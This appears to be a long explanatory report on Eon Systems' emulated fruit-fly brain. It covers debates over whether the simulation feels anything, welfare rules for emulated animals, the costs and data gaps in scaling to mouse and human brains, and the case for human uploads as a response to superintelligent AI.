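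Others are just as confident that the simulated fly feels nothing. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", partly to reassure people who worried that hobbyists were torturing the flies. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thought it unlikely that the simulated flies could feel, but admitted to "moral queasiness" about the hundreds of demonstrations then circulating.

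The best argument that Eon's fly feels something has three premises:

1. Living fruit flies have experiences.
2. Whether a system has experiences depends only on its functional organisation, meaning how its inputs, internal states and outputs affect one another.
3. Eon's simulation has the same functional organisation as a living fly, in every respect that matters for experience.

Eon seems to accept the premise about functional organisation, though Andregg has not set the argument out this way. According to Wright, the company believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious because it would reproduce the firing of every neuron.

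### Do living flies have experiences?

In this debate, an animal has experiences if there is something it is like to be that animal, even if it never reflects on itself. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein made the best-known case that insects have experiences in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They argue that the human capacity for experience depends on the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. It combines information from the senses with information about the body's needs and movements to build a single model of the animal in its surroundings. In insects, a region called the central complex does much the same job. If this modeling makes experience possible in people, insects should have the capacity too.

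Their evidence from people is that damage to the cortex tends to change what someone experiences, while damage beneath it can take away the capacity for experience. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects this, arguing that strong evidence supports the consensus view that human experience requires the cortex. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, reply to such critics that an animal that has lost its cortex differs from one that never had one. In mammals, the cortex may have taken over work that older structures still do in other animals.

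In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch classes their argument as "theory-heavy" because it starts from a theory of human consciousness and applies it to insects. The argument therefore gives people who reject that theory no reason to accept its conclusion.

Other evidence relies less on any one theory. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which male fruit flies deprived of mating sought out alcohol, and in which flies exposed to painful stimuli became hypersensitive to stimuli that had not hurt before. Some flies also seem to enjoy riding a carousel. We would readily attribute such behaviour to feelings if we saw it in people.

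The obvious objection is that insects might do all this without feeling anything. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson has asked whether bees could be "natural zombies". Chittka and colleagues give an example of how behavior can mislead. After repeated shocks that they cannot avoid, many animals stop trying to escape even when they could. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced the same effect in headless cockroaches.

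Klein and Barron reply that sceptics often treat experience as something advanced, to be accepted only when every simpler explanation fails. If experience is ancient and widespread, there is no reason to apply that rule. This is a fair answer to a demand for special proof, but it isn't evidence that insects feel. The most defensible position is probably that consciousness in insects is a realistic possibility. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness takes this position.

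### Would the right organisation be enough?

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the classic argument for thinking the simulated fly would feel something. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons in your brain one at a time with silicon chips that each responded to inputs exactly as the old neuron had. Your behaviour would never change, including what you said about your experiences. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, your experience must have disappeared during the replacement.

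Your experience might have vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, which is hard to believe. Or it might have faded gradually, so that at some stage you had only faint experiences while sincerely insisting they were vivid. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind, and concludes that the silicon brain would feel what the original felt.

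In a companion argument, a switch alternates between part of your visual system and a silicon duplicate that supposedly produces different colours. Flipping it would change your experience between, say, red and blue without your ever noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same either way, introspection might well miss a real difference.

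Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on people being good judges of their own experience. A fly makes no claims about its experience, so it cannot be absurdly mistaken about it. The arguments therefore apply to flies only if the laws connecting brains with experience are the same for every species, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer subjective experience from a simulation of a conscious system. Wright also reports that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, likens this inference to watching a simulated rainstorm and concluding that the computer must be wet inside. MediaPost quotes Seth making the same point about simulated hurricanes, which become more useful to forecasters as detail is added but never produce wind.

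The rainstorm comparison works only if experience is like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce. But a simulated calculator really adds, because adding depends only on how a system's states are organised. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like wetness or more like adding, so the rainstorm illustrates Seth's view without proving it. The charge of a category error rests on the same assumption.

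Seth's alternative to functionalism, set out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, is that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. MediaPost quotes him describing a "fundamental feeling of being alive" beneath every experience. On this view, Eon's fly lacks the basis for any experience because it has no metabolism and cannot starve, and a more accurate brain model would not change that.

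Mogensen describes a position between the two in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle would then not apply to computers, because no computer would meet its condition.

Experts disagree widely about whether and when AI could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 70% expected conscious AI by 2100.

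### Does Eon's fly have the right organisation?

To apply Chalmers's thought experiment to Eon's fly, suppose that someone replaced one neuron in a living fly with one of Shiu's model neurons. The replacement would stay silent until something stimulated it, even if the original had fired steadily at rest, and it would not release any neuropeptide that the original released. The neighbouring cells would receive different signals, and the fly might behave differently, as flies did when Shiu's team interfered with neuropeptides in a single type of feeding neuron. The argument that replacement preserves experience would therefore fail at the first neuron, even if Chalmers is right about perfect replacements.

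The simulated fly's lack of resting activity probably matters more than its inability to form long-term memories. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form them either, and they are plainly conscious. But without a stimulus the simulated brain is completely silent, and even a strong taste of sugar activates only a tiny part of it. In people, a nearly silent brain goes with deep coma or very deep anaesthesia.

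The evidence that living flies feel does not carry over to the simulation either. The fly that seeks alcohol and the fly that stays hypersensitive after an injury are both in a state that outlasts its cause and changes how they respond to other things. Eon's brain model has no such states. Barron and Klein's theory gives one of the best reasons to think living flies feel, but little reason to think the simulated fly does. It holds that experience requires a single model that combines the senses, the body's needs and its movements. The simulation lacks much of this. The simulated fly has no bodily needs, and nobody has reported whether its central complex keeps track of which way it is facing.

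Eon's best reply is that nobody knows which details matter for experience. The model includes all the wiring of the central complex, and Klein and Barron say the capacity for experience depends on a brain's structure and the kind of processing it does. A model that leaves out hunger might therefore keep the capacity and lose only some of the feelings. That is possible, but the simulated central complex would also have to do that kind of processing, and the feeding and grooming tests are no evidence that it does. The behaviour in the video does not help Eon's case either, because, as the Carboncopies Foundation points out, controlling a body is separate from having thoughts, memories and feelings that are good or bad.

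### What a better model would change

The argument's support for experience in the simulation can be written as a product:

P(flies feel) × P(organisation is enough) × P(the simulation has it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives a minimum probability that the simulation feels something, since it might do so for a different reason. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first two premises a probability of 50% each and the last one 1%. The product is 0.25%, or one in 400. It is low mainly because of the last premise, so this person can dismiss the idea that the current simulated fly feels anything without taking a side on whether insects or computers can feel.

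If Eon added resting activity, neuromodulators, hunger and learning, and the model closely matched recordings from living flies, the last number might rise to 80% and the product to 20%. Someone who shares Seth's view would still put the middle number near zero, so their product would barely change. The disagreement would then be about whether organisation is enough, which no improvement to the model can settle.

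Eon plans to simulate a mouse brain next, and there is little doubt that a living mouse can feel. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness recognised consciousness in all mammals in 2012. If the first number were close to 100% and the others stayed the same, the product would be about 40%. The possibility that an emulation feels also becomes harder to dismiss as the emulation becomes more faithful.

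### Precaution towards emulated animals

Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should take precautions proportionate to the risk towards any being for which sentience is a realistic possibility. These precautions need not include strong rights. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), Birch calls it untenable to grant robust rights to individual insects, and it would be strange to protect a simulated fly more than a living one.

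Anders Sandberg, one of Eon's advisers, proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, researchers would have to do very little for a simulated fruit fly, because laboratories rarely need ethical approval for experiments on living flies. They would have to do much more for a simulated mouse. If a procedure would require pain relief in a living mouse, the simulated one would need an equivalent, which could be easier to provide because a programmer can block the pain signals completely.

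How much we owe an emulation also depends on what it might feel. Klein and Barron think people would have more reason to care about insects if they felt pain than if they felt mildly sleepy. In a commentary on their work, Lamey asks whether a conscious creature that could not feel pain would have any moral standing, and he thinks ethicists have yet to answer that question. The stimuli in Eon's video are sugar and a touch on the antennae, and neither is an obvious source of suffering.

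The current simulated fly could hardly benefit from the rich environment Eon has promised. Enrichment helps laboratory animals that explore, learn and suffer from monotony, but the brain model has no lasting state that monotony could change. If the simulation can feel anything, the choice of which neurons to activate matters far more than the surroundings. Eon's experiment with neurons that detect approaching objects would be a more sensible place to start considering the fly's welfare, because it activated an escape circuit in a model that had no way to escape.

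Repeating experiments many times would also multiply any harm to a mouse emulation that might suffer. Shiu's search for the neurons necessary for feeding in the fly model took 48,000 one-second runs, or more than 13 hours of simulated brain activity. Eon could reduce the risk by testing unpleasant stimuli on parts of the brain model first, limiting runs of the whole brain, and having outsiders review experiments that activate pain pathways.

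It would be wise to agree on such rules before the mouse exists. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that people have no incentive to discount the interests of brain emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. A company whose business is emulation has more of an incentive, and that incentive will grow if drug companies start paying to run experiments on simulated mice.

Appearances will be a poor guide to whether the rules are working. Seth warns in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that systems could cause social and ethical problems merely by seeming conscious. A simulated mouse might limp and squeak because of its body software and feel nothing, and a mouse brain running without a body could be in pain and show no outward sign of it. Reviewers would have to compare activity in the brain model with recordings from living mice that are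 in pain.

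## From fly to mouse to human: the plan, the costs and the missing data

Eon's next animal is the mouse. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and humans are to follow. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, puts the mouse brain at about 70 million neurons, 560 times as many as the fly's. (Measured against the finished FlyWire map, the ratio is closer to 500.)

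### Roadmap, staff and money

Eon wants a wiring map of the mouse brain and recordings of its activity. It plans to make the map with expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue until a light microscope can show its fine detail. Nemitz reports that the company is also collecting recordings of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and of voltage, which can show single spikes.

Eon had already set a two-year deadline in a November 2024 job advertisement, which used the phrase "within the next two years". That period ended in November 2026. By early December, Eon did not appear to have announced a mouse emulation, or even a wiring map of a mouse brain. Its technical post gave no date for the mouse. Asked about the human brain, Andregg replied that the timing "really depends on funding", according to Mindplex.

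The only funding round with public details is a small seed round of $3.5 million, led by Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin data-storage network. Untapped Ventures, a venture capital firm, announced in an undated post that it had joined the round. The post names Andregg, Shiu and Aurelia Song, who also runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, and lists Song as chief science officer. By March 2026, Mindplex described Song as an adviser, along with the economist Robin Hanson. Kenneth Hayworth, the angriest critic of the upload claim, says he too had advised Eon privately, and that his most important advice was not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence.

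Two days after the video came out, Wissner-Gross said in an interview that Eon was starting to raise money for the mouse and that the fly had begun as a side project. He also expected people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in five to ten years. This comes from TBPN Digest's summary, *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), which misspells Eon's name throughout, so its details may be unreliable.

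### How much bigger a mouse brain is

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led their project. The last row covers maps detailed enough to show synapses.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | 1–1.5 million mm³ |
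| Images of the whole brain at 10 nm | 80 terabytes | about 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| Hardware to simulate very simple neurons | a gaming computer | about 20 graphics processors | about 20,000 graphics processors |
| Largest volume mapped | whole brain | 1 mm³ (about 0.2%) | 1 mm³ (about 0.00007%) |

Neuron counts understate the difference in scale between a fly brain and a mouse brain. The mouse has 500 times as many neurons, but its brain has about 11,000 times the volume, because each neuron is larger and branches more. If synapses are as dense throughout the mouse brain as they are in its cortex, the brain has around 220 billion of them, some 4,000 times as many as in the FlyWire wiring diagram.

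In 2025 a large consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, almost ten times as many as FlyWire's map of the fly brain. A whole mouse brain has about 440 times the volume, and proofreaders have so far corrected only a small fraction of the neurons in this one cubic millimetre. Untapped Ventures' post describes the recent completion of a map of a whole mouse brain with some 75 million neurons, but no such map exists.

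According to Schons, the US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. Eon's current deadline for emulating an entire mouse brain is also around 2028. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites researchers who expect a mouse brain map to take another 10 to 15 years.

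The main obstacle to simulating a human brain is the lack of a wiring map, not computing power. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mostly because the processors had to wait for messages from one another. With no wiring map, the team guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's head. Such a scan is far too coarse to show a single cell, so the simulation had almost none of a human brain's actual wiring.

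### The step that automation has to make cheaper

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the automated tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total. The whole project could take 17 years.

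Schons writes that a person takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct one fly neuron, but 40 hours or more to correct one mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, correcting 70 million mouse neurons would take about 1.4 million person-years, while the FlyWire map took 33 person-years.

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tool that reduces this human work about 80-fold. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins.

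An 80-fold saving would cut Wellcome's proofreading figure to $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. The whole map would then cost roughly $300–550 million. This agrees with Schons, who puts a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars once proofreading is basically automatic, though he also describes a five-year path costing $100 million.

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of larval zebrafish cost around $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons cost more to map because they are much larger, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total price would have to fall to about $14 per neuron for a mouse (Schons rounds this to $10) and about one cent for a human. PATHFINDER could make the mouse target achievable, but the human target would require a further thousandfold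 reduction.

Published maps do not show these savings yet. Proofreading took about 0.24 person-years per thousand neurons for FlyWire, 0.25 for the female brain-and-cord map and 0.26 for the male map. People did most of that work before Google released PATHFINDER, so the lack of improvement is not evidence that the tool fails. Nobody has yet shown an 80-fold saving across a whole mouse brain.

### Swelling the brain to see it

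Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, could also make the imaging cheaper. Researchers preserve the brain chemically and infuse it with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and expands the tissue with it. A light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres. If the tissue has expanded to 20 times its original width, that limit corresponds to about 10 nanometres in the original brain, which is fine enough to follow a neuron's thinnest branches.

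Expanding tissue 20-fold in every direction increases its volume 8,000-fold. A mouse brain would grow to about 3.5 litres and a human brain to about 10,000 litres, so researchers have to process the tissue in pieces.

The technique can also identify proteins. Different receptors look alike in the grey images from electron microscopes, but researchers can wash swollen tissue with fluorescent antibodies that each stick to one protein. In a fly, this might show whether glutamate excites or inhibits the receiving neuron at each synapse, which Shiu's team had to assume.

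Colour can also help with tracing. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons produce random combinations of 18 protein tags, and each combination acts as a barcode. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible combinations. If a traced branch stops and another with the same barcode starts nearby, software can join them without human help.

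That is not enough to give each of 70 million neurons its own barcode, which would take at least 27 tags. Even among the 120,000 neurons in the published cubic millimetre, more than a third would share a barcode with another neuron if every combination were equally likely. But the barcodes only have to tell apart fragments that might plausibly belong together, so sharing is less serious than it sounds. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

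Imaging speed is still a problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on an online forum, bases its estimates on the most advanced current method, which imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 330 years for a mouse brain and 900,000 for a human one. Other microscopes already collect data 56 times as quickly, but not at the necessary resolution. If someone combined that speed with that resolution, six microscopes could image a mouse brain in a year, and 16,000 could image a human brain in the same time. Imaging the human brain would cost perhaps $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion using electron microscopy.

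### What the emulations might cost

An emulation needs more than a map of the brain, and Schons thinks a well-validated one of a fly-sized brain would cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a first human one to cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

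He also puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions he gives for the whole emulation. The map figure is his mouse estimate multiplied by 1,000 at today's equipment prices, so he presumably expects those prices to fall before anyone attempts a human brain. Both figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

Eon's seed round would cover about a thirtieth of Schons's budget for a fly-sized brain and a third of one percent of his budget for the mouse. The company may have raised more since without announcing it, but to emulate a mouse brain by 2028 it would need far less money and time than he estimates.

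Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as people who follow AI expect, because so much of the work is handling tissue and running experiments one after another. His argument is more convincing for experiments than for tracing, where AI has already removed much of the human labour. Better software cannot make a gel swell faster or replace recordings that have to be made while the mouse is alive.

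### Is the mouse only a question of scale?

Wissner-Gross was much more confident. In a passage Clark quotes, he wrote that if a fly brain can now close the loop between sensing and moving, "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind".

This is largely right about mapping. Teams prepare, image and trace a mouse brain in much the same way as a fly's, and the price is falling. The laboratory tests of the fly model also support his argument, because they show that wiring can predict a good deal about feeding and grooming. If it had predicted nothing, there would be little reason to spend a billion dollars on a mouse brain. Errors in single model neurons may also cancel out better in a bigger brain.

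But his argument depends on the closed loop, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Eon's team connected the fly's brain and body by hand. They would have to choose new connections for a mouse, and they couldn't work those out from the fly.

On X, Andregg called scanning a human brain "a known engineering problem" and said the biggest uncertainty was "the neuron modeling part", Mindplex reports. More microscopes and better tracing will not by themselves reduce that uncertainty, as people who study a much smaller animal have found.

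### Forty years of trying to emulate a worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, combining images from several worms. The animal has 302 neurons and roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, which is fewer synapses than some single mouse neurons have.

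Zanichelli and colleagues trace later attempts to simulate the worm. Researchers built a mathematical model of its crawling in 1991, and others planned complete simulations later in the decade but never built them. A Japanese-led project simulated the worm's motor control in 2005, using machine learning to guess properties of neurons that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a detailed simulated body that can crawl. In its current version, the neurons move the body but receive no sensory feedback from it, so Eon's fly is ahead in that respect.

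The best recent attempt is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted synapse strengths until the network's activity matched recordings from real worms. The model still includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, has one main behaviour and cannot learn.

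The Carboncopies Foundation concludes that there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. It thinks the hard part is now building and testing models rather than collecting data. Schons thinks the obstacle is still a lack of data. They are partly talking about different things, since researchers have had a wiring map of the worm for four decades but still lack good recordings of its neurons at work.

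The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, for minutes at a time. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, which makes individual cells hard to track. One group pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds at most. Judging from how fast the predictions improved with more data, the group would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict two minutes ahead.

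The worm is good evidence that a wiring map does not quickly lead to an emulation, but it is weaker evidence about mice. Most worm neurons do not spike, and the animal relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses, so a method that fails on worms might do better on a fly or a mouse. The field has also never had much money or coordination. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, still considers the worm the most promising route to emulation, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. If he is right, companies are less likely to find out what they are missing because they are skipping the worm.

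### Recording a brain too big to see into

Recording the activity of a whole brain is much harder in a mouse than in a fly. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, or 1.4% of the neurons in its brain, sampling each about 20 times a second. To catch every spike, they would need to sample all 70 million about 200 times a second, which would produce 700 times as much data. Faster cameras will not be enough because light scatters in deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli's team expects that recording whole mammalian brains cell by cell will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

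Researchers may soon be able to record most of a fly's brain and check a model against the recordings. For a mouse, they will have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, using rules learned from smaller animals. Nobody has such rules yet. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

A mouse model would also be harder to test. Shiu's team could switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time because researchers can target single cell types more precisely in flies than in other laboratory animals. A mouse model would produce far more predictions than a fly model, and researchers could check a smaller share of them. The difference is therefore one of kind as well as scale, because researchers would have to rely on an inference for the mouse that they can largely avoid for the fly.

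### Synapses that change

Unlike Eon's fly, a living brain constantly adjusts its connections. Heavy use can change a synapse's strength within a second. Learning strengthens or weakens synapses over minutes and hours, and synapses form and disappear over days and weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares a model without these changes to an artificial neural network with frozen weights, and predicts that the model would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not much longer.

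Flies also learn, but they can groom and feed without practice, so a fixed map can account for much of the behaviour in Eon's video. Mammals depend more on what they learn after birth. A fixed model of a mouse might sniff and walk convincingly but be unable to find its way back to a nest it had just left. Even Nexithon Technologies, which is enthusiastic about how much the fly's wiring can do, says the missing piece is the ability to learn.

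No wiring map can supply the rules for these changes. Electron and expansion microscopy both destroy the brain, so they show each synapse at only one moment, not how it changes. The forum essay suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and destroying them at set times to read out their state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many it would take. The rules are probably similar from one individual to the next, so the field might have to pay for most of this work only once.

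Small errors in the rules could matter a good deal. Some common drugs alter people's moods or memories by slightly changing the brain's chemistry. The essay suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble someone who had taken such a drug for years, still recognisable but learning and feeling differently.

### Pairing wiring with activity and chemistry

The most valuable data for emulation come from recording an animal's neurons and then mapping the same animal's brain. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the consortium behind the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex first recorded 76,000 cells in the visual cortex of a mouse watching video clips, then overlaid the activity on the wiring. A modeller can use such data to test whether the connections between two neurons predict how they respond to the same scene.

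Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google are trying to do the same for a whole brain. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it responded to moving images and other stimuli, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In his essay, Schons expected the wiring map to be finished in 2026 and proofreading to be the slowest part again.

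For the fly, one group has proposed measuring how strongly each neuron affects the others by activating neurons with light and recording the response. Testing every pair among 140,000 neurons would take nearly 20 billion measurements. But only about one pair in 10,000 shares a synapse, so using the wiring map to choose which pairs to test could reduce that to about two million. The measured strengths would replace Shiu's assumption that every synapse is equally strong. This approach depends on neurons without a direct connection having little direct effect on each other, and the worm's chemical signalling is a reason to be careful about assuming that.

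Other groups are trying to spread the tools. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly connectome and who now wants to apply the technology across biology. His effort aims to make maps rather than emulations, and has more than five times the money Eon raised in its seed round.

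Zanichelli's team recommends collecting all these kinds of data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and finding out which details a model needs before anyone funds a mammal emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which reproduces their summary, calls faithful emulation of small brains "the necessary first step". Shiu helped write that report, yet Eon plans to have a mouse emulation by 2028, although it has not shown that its fly model is faithful beyond a few circuits.

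## The case for brain emulation as an answer to superintelligent AI

Eon wants to move on from flies and mice to people because of what its founders expect from AI. In the thread that announced the uploaded fly, Andregg argued that emulation would let humans flourish alongside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is coming, and the open questions are what form it takes and who gets to participate.
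2. By default, a few laboratories will build opaque systems, and everyone else will have to hope that these are aligned, meaning that they pursue goals people would endorse.
3. An accurate upload of a person would keep that person's values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions.
4. An upload could run faster than a living brain, and so keep up with AI.

Many people who worry about AI would accept the first two premises. The other two are much more contentious. The argument also depends on human emulation arriving early enough to matter, and Andregg does not discuss this in the thread.

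Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of the company's homepage, goes further, saying that a "digital human is aligned by definition" and calling uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence". The page is at a preview address, so Eon may never have adopted this wording.

### From a roadmap to a safety plan

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical requirements for emulating a human brain in a 2008 roadmap, when the idea was "largely theoretical", according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what cheap emulations might do to society. Sandberg and Hanson both advise Eon Systems.

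Rapid progress in AI gave researchers a new reason to pursue brain emulation. In May 2023, Sandberg co-chaired a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, including Hanson and Andregg. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the hope behind the meeting, that software based directly on human brains would share human values. Sandberg titled his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" The organisers thought the strategy could work only if advanced AI was not extremely close and a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation without creating new dangers.

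David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a more specific plan at the workshop. He proposed uploading AI alignment researchers and running them at high speed. Later that year he discussed the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart in an online dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. The dialogue's host compares it to OpenAI's proposal at the time to build an automated alignment researcher, but thinks a copy of a human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model would. According to Foresight Institute, a second workshop in 2024 brought together 60 experts to discuss how emulation and other neurotechnology might help with alignment.

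Dalrymple's plan requires less than Andregg's, since a few dozen uploads might be enough. If 50 uploaded researchers ran at ten times normal speed, they would do 500 person-years of thinking each year. Their experiments would not speed up as much, because they would still have to wait as long as anyone else for an AI model to train.

### Which would come first?

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down substantially. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR, an AI evaluation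 group, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Most forecasts put human emulation decades later. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 and asked when a worm, a mouse and a human would be emulated. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation existing by 2075 and a 50% chance by 2125. People who want to build emulations are more optimistic. Schons hopes for one by the late 2040s, and Dalrymple thought his plan might work before 2040 with unlimited funding. Wissner-Gross gave the earliest forecast for uploads in the March 2026 interview that TBPN Digest summarised.

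| Milestone | Forecast | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| People moving their minds to the cloud | 2031–2036 | Wissner-Gross |
| Human uploads | Possibly before 2040, with unlimited funding | Dalrymple |
| First human emulation | Late 2040s | Schons |
| Worm emulation | 2045 | Median neuroscientist |
| Mouse emulation | 2065 | Median neuroscientist |
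| Human emulation | 2125 | Median neuroscientist |

All of these dates are uncertain. Only 7% of the conference attendees and 12% of the memory specialists the survey reached responded, and they answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. But the gap between the AI and upload dates is so large that even if the superhuman AI researcher arrived ten years later than Lifland and colleagues expect, Wissner-Gross's forecast would be the only one in the table that clearly put uploads first.

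Eon's draft homepage is more optimistic still. It offers the first human uploads in "Year 2" of an undated plan, at $7 million and four months per person. It gives Eon's current scanning rate as one cubic millimetre of brain a month. A human brain is at least a million cubic millimetres, so Eon would have to scan at least 250,000 times as fast to finish one in four months. Eon says its rate is accelerating and plans to run many microscopes in parallel, but this would still be a very large increase for two years.

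Proponents reply that AI will speed up emulation as well, and that it already does much of the neuron tracing. One participant in the dialogue thought AI could help next with modelling a nervous system from its wiring, then with smarter ways of taking the images, and then with engineering the microscopes. The last step would be managing the manufacture and repair of the microscopes, of which the plan needs about 600,000 by the dialogue's estimate. The participant thought this would require near-superintelligent AI that could maintain a fleet of robots without people.

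This reply creates a difficulty, because an AI that could do the hardest steps would be close to the superintelligent AI that emulation was supposed to precede. The same participant observed that a friendly superintelligence would speed up the whole project. That is surely true, but by then someone would already have solved the problem the uploads were meant to solve.

Emulation could still arrive in time if AI became good enough to transform neuroscience and then stayed short of superintelligence for a decade or more. A deliberate slowdown might create that period. The dialogue's host presented uploading as a "third way", an alternative both to slowing AI down and to making alignment researchers more productive. On current forecasts, uploading looks more like something to pursue during a slowdown than an alternative to one.

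By 2023, Dalrymple himself was working on a different safety plan, based on mathematical proofs about what AI systems will do. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he has since turned to whether well-aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and band together to defend them.

### Could an upload keep up?

Andregg supports his premise about speed by noting that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But transistor speed is a poor guide to how fast an emulation would run, because simulating one neuron takes many transistor operations and the results have to travel between chips. The largest simulation so far, with 86 billion very simple neurons, ran 120 times slower than a living brain. Running it ten times faster than a living brain would require a 1,200-fold speedup, and more detailed neurons would need even more computing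 power.

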